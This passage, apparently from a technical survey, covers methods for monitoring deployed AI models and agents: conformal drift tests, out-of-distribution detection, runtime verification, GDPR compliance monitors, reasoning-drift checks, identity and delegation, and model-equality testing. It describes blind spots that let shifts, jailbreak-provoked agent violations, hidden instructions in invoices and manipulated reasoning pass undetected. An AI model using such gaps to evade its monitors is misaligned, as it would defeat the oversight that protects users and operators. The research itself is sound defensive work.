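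### A large shift that leaves the scores unchanged

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, January 2026) constructs a drastic change that leaves the p-values uniform. Each case consists of an input X and a correct answer Y. Before the change, both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 1/2. Given an input x, the correct answer has mean x/2 and variance 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. The score is the probability density of this conditional distribution at the correct answer. Computing it requires knowing the correct answer, and it is the ideal score for making prediction intervals as narrow as possible.

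The shifts in the means that this test cannot detect lie on a line:

1. The density depends on a case only through the size of the residual, R = Y − X/2.
2. Move the means to (a, b) and keep the variances and the correlation. R is still normal with variance 3/4, but its mean is now b − a/2.
3. The scores keep their distribution exactly when this mean is 0, which requires b = a/2.

For any correlation ρ and standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y, the condition is

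change in the mean of Y = ρ(σ_Y/σ_X) × change in the mean of X.

Hallberg Szabadváry simulated 10,000 cases before each shift and 10,000 after it.

| New means | Distance moved | Mean residual | Capital after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 1 | Rises above 10^255 |
| (20, 10) | 22.4 | 0 | Never rises |

The shift to (20, 10) moves the data so far that a plot would immediately show the old and new cases as two separate clusters.

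However, this covariate drift is harmless because the predictions are as good as before. For an input of 20, the old rule predicts 10, and the correct answers still centre on 10. Prediction intervals have the same average width as before and contain the answer as often as they should.

The smaller shift is concept drift. After the move to (2, 2), the mean answer for an input x is 1 + x/2, so predictions are too low by 1 on average. An interval that used to contain 95% of the answers would now contain about 79%. The test thus detects the harmful shift and misses the harmless one, as an operator would want. Vovk and colleagues similarly conclude that scores that use labels can miss covariate drift that the predictor handles well, but that the predictor needs no retraining in that case.

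### The detectable and hidden parts of a shift

The good result in the Gaussian example does not hold in general. In a later paper, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) proves that if the cases are independent, no test built on a score can detect a shift that preserves the score's distribution. The scores are then still independent draws from a single distribution, so their ranks are as random as before and the p-values stay uniform.

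Most shifts change the scores a little and other things more. Let P be the old distribution of cases and T the new one. The paper measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖T) = Σ P(z) · ln(P(z)/T(z)),

which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they diverge. It then splits the total into two parts:

D(P‖T) = D(P_S‖T_S) + hidden part,

where P_S and T_S are the distributions of the scores. The hidden part is the average divergence between old and new cases that have the same score.

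Suppose a bank's score records only whether a payment is low or high. The last column of the table shows Q*, the distribution closest to the new one among those that give the same scores as before.

| Payment | Old (P) | New (T) | Same scores as before (Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, domestic | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Low, foreign | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| High, domestic | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| High, foreign | 10% | 30% | 25% |

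The share of high payments rises from 50% to 60%, which contributes 0.02 to the divergence. The share of foreign payments rises from 20% to 50%, which contributes 0.19, or about 90% of the total, but does not affect the score. Under Q*, the share of foreign payments also rises to 50%, but the scores do not change, so no test based on them can detect the shift.

### Errors in the hidden part

Missing a shift is harmless if the hidden part doesn't affect whether the outputs are right. The second paper gives two examples where it does.

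One is another Gaussian example, with a correlation of 0.8 and the same type of score. This score depends on the size of the residual but not its sign, so it cannot distinguish an answer above the prediction from one equally far below it. Hallberg Szabadváry constructed shifts that change the signs of the residuals but preserve their sizes, and the capital never triggered an alarm. After one such shift, about 92% of the correct answers lie above the old prediction by the paper's formula, compared with 50% before.

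Intervals centred on the prediction still contain the answer as often as before. But suppose a company adds up 1,000 of these predictions to forecast its total costs. Before the change, errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out, and the total was typically wrong by about 19 units. After the change, the forecast is about 460 units too low. The score missed this even with the labels because it discarded the sign of each error. The plain difference between answer and prediction, which was the fastest score using ratings in the wine test, would have kept the sign.

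The other example uses images and no labels. A classifier recognised handwritten digits with 92.6% accuracy, and the score was its confidence in its top answer. When handwritten letters replaced the digits, the capital grew exponentially. Hallberg Szabadváry then selected letters on which the classifier was about as confident as on the digits, and the capital followed the same course as it had with digits.

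The classifier can answer only with a digit, so it is wrong on every letter. Its average confidence hardly changes, so the confidence-based accuracy estimate described in the previous section would also hardly change while the true accuracy fell to zero. If the score had been the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer, every letter would have scored zero and the test would have detected the change quickly.

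The test caught ordinary letters, and getting past it took deliberate selection. The experiment therefore proves that a severe failure can occur in real image data while the scores still match, but it does not show how often this happens by accident. The paper warns that an attacker who knows the score could make such a selection. A more likely accident is a shift that is mostly hidden but partly detectable, which the test would detect late.

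### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A person would have spotted the letters immediately. Out-of-distribution detection tries to do this automatically by recognising kinds of input that the training data do not contain. This is hard because the detector has to learn from familiar inputs alone.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when it is possible to learn to detect unfamiliar data. They call detection learnable if, as the familiar training data grow, some method approaches the lowest error its type of model can achieve. The same method must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They prove that no method can if the pairs are unrestricted, because the two distributions may overlap.

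Training data alone can't determine which payments a bank should flag, because the answer also depends on how common unfamiliar payments are. Suppose foreign payments of about $80 make up a tenth of a bank's familiar payments and all of its payments of some unfamiliar kind. If the unfamiliar kind makes up half of all new payments, the bank should flag foreign payments of about $80, since most of them are unfamiliar. If it makes up 1%, the bank should let them pass, even though the training data are the same.

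Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because finite training data leave gaps between examples and an unfamiliar input could fall into any of them. For standard fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, but that detection is possible when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* for AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one.

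Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They confirm that detection may not be learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and a method can use as many training examples as each distribution requires. But detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two kinds of input. The detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar inputs.

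A detector that looks only at the classifier's confidence cannot use such a distance between letters and digits. Li and colleagues argue that most detectors have a problem of this kind. They measure either how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data or how uncertain the classifier is, and neither is a measure of whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them, because it never had to learn the features that distinguish aeroplanes.

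In one of their experiments, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks had to recognise dogs as unfamiliar. A detector based on feature distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. They also tested uncertainty-based detectors on 14 larger image classifiers. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed, the detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Such detectors can also flag familiar images. A photograph from the training distribution that contains several objects makes the classifier uncertain about which one to name.

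On text, the detectors missed more than 90% of the examples from two datasets that a language classifier had not trained on. One of them, SNLI, has the same task as the training data but different sentences, so the classifier may still have answered the missed examples correctly.

The problem shrinks slowly as models get larger. Adding a category for "anything else" to the classifier helps only if its training examples resemble what arrives later. When Li and colleagues used cups and skyscrapers as examples, the classifier recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. Training a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar examples improved detection on most tests with new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by over 10%.

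### Using several scores

One remedy is to monitor several scores that discard different information. In the first Gaussian example, Hallberg Szabadváry suggests adding the Mahalanobis distance, which is a case's distance from the centre of the old data, adjusted for their spread and correlation. By this measure, (20, 10) is 20 units from the centre and (2, 2) only 2.3, so the large shift becomes obvious. But this shift was harmless, and the operator now has to find out whether the alarm signals a real problem.

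Running several tests also requires stricter thresholds. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 1% with five tests, each needs a threshold of 500 instead of 100. If the capital grows at a steady rate, this lengthens the delay by about 35%, since ln 500 is 1.35 times ln 100. That modest increase is worth accepting to close a known gap in detection. Even together, the scores discard some information, and the tests cannot detect a shift confined to it.

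### Likelihood ratios

A score can also target a particular failure. The likelihood ratio, t(z)/p(z), divides the probability of a case under the failure by its probability in correct operation. *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this ratio is the most powerful score for conformal tests of a change from correct operation to that failure. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) proves a related result for locating a change in recorded data. In the table of payments above, the ratios are 0.5, 2, 0.75 and 3, so each kind of payment gets a different score and no part of the shift is hidden.

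However, the operator has to know t, which means specifying the failure in advance or collecting examples of it. *ARC* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to estimate when extreme values are common or the distribution shifts. A ratio designed for one failure may also miss another. If z contains only the inputs, the ratio is always 1 under pure concept drift, so even a perfect specification of the failure does not help without labels.

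### Weighted tests

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use labels and also try to avoid alarms over harmless drift. Their method runs two conformal tests. One compares only inputs, while the main test scores each case by how far the model's prediction is from the correct answer. When the input test detects a change, the method starts weighting the older cases in the main test. For example, if young patients are now twice as common in a hospital, older records of young patients count twice when the main test ranks a new score. Together, the two tests suggest what kind of change has occurred, which the paper illustrates with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection.

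| Input test | Weighted test | Suggested diagnosis | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate drift | More young adults, whose risk is easy to predict |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Extreme covariate drift | Much older patients than in the training data |
| No change | Alarm | Concept drift | A new strain that is especially severe in children |

On medical-expenditure data with a harmless shift, the ordinary conformal test raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted test did not. On three datasets with concept drift, the weighted test needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the drift. A method that tracked how often prediction intervals missed the answer needed 537, 603 and 803, with the same limit on false alarms. The ordinary conformal test was about as fast as the weighted one, so the advantage of the weights is fewer needless alarms.

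The diagnosis depends on what information the two scores keep. The input test uses the distance to similar cases, so it may miss a shift in the inputs that barely changes those distances. An alarm from the main test would then look like concept drift. If the main test scores only the size of an error, it can miss a change in the error's sign. The limit on false alarms requires that new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones, a condition that Prinster and colleagues added when they corrected an earlier version of their theorem. Most importantly, the main test needs the correct answer for each case it scores, so a hospital can include a patient only after establishing whether they developed sepsis.

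## Trajectory monitoring and identity checks: whether the process was as permitted

A hospital that monitors its sepsis model by tracking the model's errors has to wait for each patient's outcome. An operator without outcomes can still check whether a system took the right steps in the right order, under the right account and with the right model, because these checks don't require knowing the correct answer.

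Such checks matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as a database or a payment system. The ordered record of these steps is the agent's trajectory. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) say that each step contains the agent's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action it takes and the result. They argue that many failures are visible only in this record. An agent may misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of it until much later, and agents that fix software issues often take more than 40 steps.

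Some rules concern only the trajectory. If a manager must approve an invoice before an agent pays it, an agent that pays first has broken the rule even if the invoice was correct.

### Checking a rule step by step

Runtime verification turns a rule into a small program that reads events one at a time. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts on the events so far:

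- Satisfied: every possible continuation obeys the rule.
- Violated: no possible continuation obeys it.
- Inconclusive: some continuations obey it and others do not.

A monitor for the rule "no payment before approval" gives the verdict "inconclusive" until an approval or a payment arrives. The verdict then becomes "satisfied" if the approval came first or "violated" if the payment did, and it never changes after that.

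| Step | Approval first | Verdict | Payment first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice | Inconclusive | Agent reads invoice | Inconclusive |
| 2 | Agent looks up supplier | Inconclusive | Agent looks up supplier | Inconclusive |
| 3 | Manager approves | Satisfied | Agent pays | Violated |
| 4 | Agent pays | Satisfied | Manager approves | Violated |

Both trajectories contain the same four events in a different order, so a monitor that only counts tool calls could not tell them apart.

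One approval satisfies the rule permanently, even if the agent then pays a second invoice that nobody approved. A company would more likely want each invoice to have its own approval, which requires a separate copy of the monitor for each invoice. That broader rule can never be permanently satisfied, because another invoice could always arrive and be paid without approval.

### Rules that no finite record can decide

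The limits in the earlier sections came from information that never reached the monitor. A runtime-verification monitor may receive every event so far and still be unable to reach a verdict, because the verdict can depend on events that have not happened yet.

Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually be answered. No finite record can establish that the rule was broken, since an open request may still be answered, or that it was satisfied, since a future request may wait forever.

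Pnueli and Zaks gave the first formal definition of monitorability in 2006. A rule is monitorable after a given record if some finite continuation would produce a verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a record with no such continuation an "ugly prefix", and they call a rule monitorable if it has none.

| Rule | Can a finite record satisfy it? | Can a finite record violate it? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
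| The agent never opens a medical file | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent eventually files its report | Yes | No | Yes |
| No payment before approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every request is eventually answered | No | No | No |

Rules of the last kind are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 rules from a collection of specifications used in practice, and 43 of the monitors could only return "inconclusive". *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) starts from this result and proposes a more tolerant interpretation of such rules, so that more of them can yield a verdict. Bauer also proves that deciding whether a rule is monitorable is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general test is unlikely to exist.

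Adding a deadline often solves the problem. The rule "Every request gets an answer within 24 hours" is broken as soon as a request has waited longer than that. But this rule is stricter than the original, which an answer after 25 hours would have satisfied.

A monitor may never reach a verdict, even on a monitorable rule. For example, a rule might allow an agent to work only with test data or live data until a supervisor signs off, and require that the sign-off eventually come if the agent ever uses live data. This rule has the same form as an example from Bauer and colleagues. It is monitorable because a sign-off would satisfy it and sending an email before the sign-off would violate it. But if an agent uses live data forever without a sign-off, it breaks the rule while the monitor reports "inconclusive" at every step. The monitor reports the same for an agent that obeys the rule by only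 ever using test data.

### A compliance monitor for personal data

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, apply runtime verification to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Their monitor, C-Trace, enforces four rules:

- Consent: the agent uses personal data for a purpose such as marketing only after the person has agreed to it.
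- Purpose: the agent uses the data only for purposes that its operator has declared.
- Minimisation: each tool call contains only the kinds of data that its purpose requires.
- Erasure: after a person asks for deletion, the agent does not disclose that person's identifier again.

The monitor intercepts every message and tool call. A program called an extractor labels each one with the kinds of personal data it contains, and the monitor adds the purpose. The monitor then checks the rules against the dialogue so far and lets the message or call through, removes some of its data, or blocks it entirely.

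Suppose a customer writes, "I agreed to marketing yesterday, just sign me up." Nothing in the message shows whether this is true. C-Trace looks for an earlier consent event, which only the shop's own opt-in system can create. If it finds none, it blocks the marketing email.

Kahani and colleagues tested four agents, for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank. All used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and were instructed to carry out requests without refusing. The agents faced 1,600 dialogues designed to provoke violations. The table shows how often the dialogues that opened with a published jailbreak or other harmful prompt provoked violations by the shop's agent. Presidio is a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in single messages and tool calls.

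| Rule under attack | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Purpose | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Minimisation | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| Erasure | 96% | 96% | 0% |

Presidio blocked most of the excessive data collection because a date of birth or an identity number is visible in a single event. It did little against the other attacks, in which the event looks ordinary and the violation depends on earlier dialogue or the operator's policy.

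If the extractor labels every event correctly, C-Trace must catch every violation of the rules it encodes, so its zeros confirm the logic but don't show how well it would work in use. The results with faulty labels are more informative. When the researchers randomly deleted 10% of the data labels, the monitor missed up to 12% of the violations, depending on the agent and the rule. With half of the labels deleted, it missed up to 60%. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate produced false alarms in up to 16% of ordinary dialogues. Deletions did not affect the purpose rule, but only because the experiment left the purpose labels intact.

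The rules also depend on an interpretation of the law, so a monitor can apply them without error and still enforce a mistaken reading. A language model that had the text of the GDPR, but not the monitor's rules, reviewed 251 violations from unmonitored dialogues. It agreed with the researchers' classification in 88% of cases overall but only 71% for consent, partly because the law leaves room for disagreement about when an agent needs consent.

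### Learned baselines for agents

A written rule covers only what its author foresaw, so an operator can also record how an agent normally behaves and raise an alarm when its behaviour changes. There is little research on this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with how well agents behave, and only 14 papers dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays valid over time.

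*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) combines rules and learned baselines in a framework for monitoring agents. In one example, an agent analyses a market, contacts a client and tries to execute a trade. Each step is permitted on its own, but the agent has skipped a required approval, so a rule monitor blocks the trade.

To detect drift, MI9 keeps a separate baseline of tool use for each of an agent's goals. It compares how often the agent uses each tool, and in what order, against that baseline, using statistics like those used for drift in inputs. An agent that switches from analysing data to configuring a system is expected to use different tools, so MI9 doesn't flag the change alone. It does flag a compliance agent that starts to raise fewer alerts while its goal stays the same. Because the agent may have drifted or the market may have become calmer, and the record of alerts isn't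 enough to tell which, MI9 sends such cases to a person.

No live agent took part in the evaluation. One version of Google's Gemini model wrote 1,033 scenarios, another wrote the monitoring logs, and a third run scored the results. In this test, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. It stopped 58% of attempted violations before they were complete. The existing tools did not use events such as a change of goal or a memory lookup, so part of MI9's advantage comes from observing more. The paper's "false positive rate" divides false alarms by all detections rather than by the number of sound cases, so it is not comparable with the false-alarm rates in the earlier sections. The results also do not separate the rules from the learned baselines, so they do not show how well the drift detector works on its own.

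Under some rules, events that arrive out of order can cause false alarms, although Wang and colleagues state that they can cause only misses. If the record of a manager's approval reaches the monitor after the record of the payment, a proper trajectory looks the same as one in which the agent paid before getting approval. The operator has to choose between waiting for late records, which delays payments, and accepting some false alarms.

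### The same decisions for different reasons

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes an agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change in a way that applicants could exploit. A monitor of outputs would miss this change.

Suppose the agent's written reasoning refers to income and repayment history in June, and in July it refers to how confident the applicant's letter sounds. The approval rate is 73% in both months. A monitor that compares approved applicants' incomes as well as approval rates might detect that different people now get loans. But if the same people get loans for different reasons, the change is visible only in the reasoning. Applicants who discover the new criterion could then write more confident letters.

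To detect this, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose the following procedure:

1. Collect the agent's written reasoning from test runs, at least 500 for the agents that could do the most harm. People review at least a tenth of these texts.
2. Use a fixed language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Average the vectors to get a baseline g.
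4. In operation, average the vectors of the most recent texts, for example the last 100, to get p.
5. Calculate the drift, D = 1 − cos(g, p), which is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction.
6. If D exceeds a threshold, ask a person to review the reasoning. If it exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, take the agent offline.

The threshold has to allow for chance differences between the two averages. Setting it by splitting the 500 test texts in half and measuring how much the halves differ makes it too low, because the variance of that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, while the variance of the comparison in operation is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. In the authors' simulation, a threshold set this way raised alarms for about 90% of the high-risk agents whose reasoning had not changed.

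With a threshold that matched the sample sizes, the procedure raised alarms for all seven simulated agents with altered reasoning and for none of the ten others. However, the simulation used artificial vectors as the "reasoning" and ran no language model. The alteration was also large, with drift between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold. The simulation therefore confirms that D responds when the vectors move, but does not test whether a real change of reasons would move them that far.

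Averaging also discards information. Suppose every June text has the vector (1, 0). In July, half the texts have the vector (0.6, 0.8) and half have (0.6, −0.8). The July average is (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as the June average, so D is 0 even though no July text has the June vector.

Narayanan and Nagaraj concede that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and they call drift in that reasoning a "necessary-but-not-sufficient" signal. "Necessary" is too strong, because a harmful change may produce no drift. One open problem they list is an attacker who manipulates what the agent does while keeping measured drift (D) below the threshold. An alarm also does not establish that the new reasons are worse, since the agent may have dropped a bad criterion.

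### Which agent is acting

A rule or a baseline is useful only if the monitor can identify which agent produced the trajectory. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that others can use to look up information about it. A company could then check whether an unfamiliar agent has a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident.

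Any program can copy an identifier, so the agent also has to prove that the identifier belongs to it. To do this, it can use a secret key to sign a fresh random number sent by the other party, which then checks the signature against a public record. This proves only that the program holds the key, so a program using a stolen key would also pass.

An agent's instructions or model can also change while its name and key stay the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose storing a hash of the agent's instructions, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Each time a high-risk agent runs, the system compares the stored hash with the hash of the instructions in use and suspends the agent if they differ. It also checks with the model's provider every hour for a change in the model's version.

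The benefits office from the first section could fingerprint its document index in the same way. On 3 July, the fingerprint would match the one from June because nobody had added the new income limit. The check would pass, even though the missing limit made the answer wrong.

### On whose authority it acts

An agent usually acts for somebody, and a bank or supplier dealing with it needs to know what that person has allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards for logging in and granting access, so that people can give agents limited permissions and others can trace those permissions back to the person who granted them.

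Suppose a finance manager allows an accounts agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000 until 31 July. The accounts agent delegates some of this work to a payment agent, with a limit of $1,000 until 15 July. Before accepting a payment, the bank checks three things:

- The manager signed the permission for the accounts agent, and the accounts agent signed the one for the payment agent.
- The payment agent's permission stays within the accounts agent's permission.
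- Neither permission has expired, and nobody has revoked them.

A payment of $800 on 10 July passes. If the payment agent tries to pay $3,000, the bank refuses, although the accounts agent could have made that payment itself.

Wang and colleagues include delegation chains with expiry dates in MI9 and propose reviewing an agent's permissions whenever its goal changes. Their example is a trading agent that is allowed to make small retail trades but moves on to trades worth millions without exceeding its formal permissions. A spending limit would have caught this only if someone had anticipated the need for one.

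Valid authority also does not protect against deception. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice for $800, or hides instructions to the payment agent in the invoice's text, the agent may pay it with valid credentials and within its limit.

### Which model produced the output

Many companies use models that run on a provider's computers. The provider may save money by substituting a smaller model or by quantizing the stated one, which means storing its weights at lower precision. The agent's key and permissions stay the same, so checks on them don't detect either change.

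Hardware attestation lets a customer check which model weights a machine loaded. As the software and weights load, a protected chip computes their hash. The chip then uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign the hash together with a fresh random number from the customer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the model. A match proves that the machine loaded those weights, provided that the chip is secure. The customer also needs a protected connection to that machine, because otherwise the provider could attest one machine and send answers from another.

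Most customers get only text, so they have to rely on statistics. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare completions from the provider with completions from a trusted copy of the model on the same prompts. Their test measures similarity by counting the positions at which two completions have the same token, a word or part of a word. If x and x′ are two completions from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the provider, and k is the number of matching positions, the squared distance between the two distributions is

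MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If both distributions are the same, completions match across the two sources as often as within each source, and the distance is zero.

Suppose each completion is a single word. The trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the provider's model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the provider with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The squared distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To check whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the customer can pool the two samples, randomly split the pool in two many times, and count how often the distance is at least as large.

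The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against a range of changes to the model, using an average of ten samples per prompt. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 services did not match the output distribution of the weights Meta had released.

Such a mismatch does not prove that the provider substituted a model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that two instances of the same model can be far apart by this measure, even with a reputable provider, because providers run models with different software. The test can also miss real changes. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, which is about how often a test at the 5% level flags a model that has not changed.

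A provider can also substitute another model for only some requests, chosen at random. If it substitutes one request in ten, every difference in the output frequencies shrinks to a tenth. By the 1/ε² rule from the first section, the customer may then need about 100 times as many samples to detect the substitution.

Counting matching positions also ignores how words combine. Suppose one model answers "yes, eligible" half the time and "no, ineligible" the other half, while another answers "yes, ineligible" and "no, eligible" equally often. Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the distance between them is zero, even though the second contradicts itself every time. *Model Equality Testing* also discusses measures that can detect any difference between two distributions, but argues that simpler ones like this work better with small samples.

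### The right process and a false answer

The right agent running the right model can still be wrong. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test results, so that a company can confirm it is running the version that passed. The certificate's value depends on the quality of those tests. In the paper's pilot study, the scenarios generated by its method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements.

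They also describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank in a trial. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A simulated test eventually exposed the fault. A rule such as "screen every customer before opening an account" would not have caught these errors, because the agent satisfies the rule by screening a customer, even if it misses a match.

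More checks would still miss the benefits office's error. Even if the assistant had to search the official index, open the best-matching page and have a second program confirm that its answer agreed with that page before replying, it would pass every check when the woman with an income of $2,100 asked about the benefit.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Required steps, in order | Satisfied |
| Tool use and written reasoning compared with June | No change |
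| Agent's key and fingerprints | Match |
| Permission to search the index and answer | Valid |
| Model according to attestation | As stated |

The answer she gets is still wrong. The checks support only this argument:

1. The right agent, with valid permission and the stated model, completed every required step.
2. If it completed these steps, its answer agrees with the page it retrieved.
3. Therefore its answer agrees with that page.

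To conclude that the answer is true, the office also needs the premise that the page correctly states the law in force on the day of the question. No rule over the trajectory can test this premise, because the assistant's records are the same whether or not the law changed. For the Vietnamese bank, the missing premise was that the screening step finds every customer on the list. In general, the premise is that completing the required steps leads to a true conclusion.

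The office could turn part of this premise into a step the monitor can check by requiring the comparison with the statute, described in the first section, before every answer. The rule "no answer before the page and the statute agree" has the same form as "no payment before approval", and the monitor can check it just as easily. The argument would then depend on the office's copy of the statute being correct and current, which someone would have to verify independently of the assistant.

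## Agreement between answers as evidence of truth

The benefits office can compare its page with a statute because a single text sets the income limit. For most questions users ask an assistant, no such text is available. A monitor can still collect several answers or verdicts on the same question and check whether they conflict. This assumes that true answers repeat while errors vary. A model that has learned the capital of Australia should answer Canberra every time, whereas one that has not might answer Sydney, then Melbourne.

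### Four ways to look for conflict

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compute it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At 0, the model always takes the most probable one.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides. "$2,000 a month" and "The monthly limit is 2,000 dollars" form one group.
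3. Calculate the entropy of the groups. If p_g is the share of answers in group g, then H = −Σ p_g · ln p_g. Some versions weight each answer by its probability instead of counting it once.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If six give one limit, three give another, and one gives a third limit, H is 0.90. If all ten differ in meaning, H is ln 10, or 2.30. The monitor raises an alarm when H exceeds a threshold.

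Three other monitors work without repeated sampling:

- Token probability: the monitor averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, usually as a geometric mean. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.946. A low value means that other wordings or answers were nearly as probable, so another sample might well differ.
- Self-assessment: the monitor shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of "true".
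- A judge: a second model rates the answer.

### What a repeated answer implies

Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are wrong. A monitor asks each question again, and the assistant repeats right answers 95% of the time and wrong answers a share r of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(wrong | repeated) = 0.10r / (0.10r + 0.90 × 0.95).

The table applies this to the benefits office's 10,000 answers a day.

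| Share of wrong answers that repeat (r) | Right answers that repeat | Wrong answers that repeat | Chance that a repeated answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,550 | 200 | 2.3% |
| 70% | 8,550 | 700 | 7.6% |
| 95% | 8,550 | 950 | 10.0% |

Agreement is strong evidence of truth in the top row, weak evidence in the middle row, and no evidence in the bottom row, where errors repeat as often as true answers.

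Taking more samples helps detect only errors that vary between samples. Suppose half of all errors always repeat, and the other half have a 50% chance of repeating in each new sample. One extra sample leaves 75% of errors undetected, four leave 53%, and the share never falls below 50% however many are added. Even if right answers still repeated 95% of the time, the chance that a repeated answer is wrong would never fall below 5.5%.

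### Errors that repeat

To study such errors, Tan and colleagues took a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

They tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model, using science questions from SciQ and general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For each model and question set, they compared detectors on equal numbers of inconsistent and self-consistent errors, mixed with the same number of right answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

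| Monitor | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Across all four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

Semantic entropy's failure to detect these errors follows almost entirely from how they are defined. An error that repeats in 15 samples will usually repeat in the detector's ten, so its entropy is close to zero, and correct answers cannot score below zero. If every error and 92% of correct answers scored zero, the AUROC would be 0.46, because ties count half. The results for token probability and self-assessment are more informative because neither method uses repeated samples. They show that models also tend to give these errors high probability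 and to judge them correct when asked.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors, which a model repeats when asked again, stayed about as common or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each. The larger model makes half as many errors, but 50% of them are self-consistent, up from 25%. Agreement between its answers therefore adds less evidence of truth beyond the model's overall accuracy.

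These models date from 2024 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer studies find the same kind of error, but most also use small or older models.

### Confident errors after tuning

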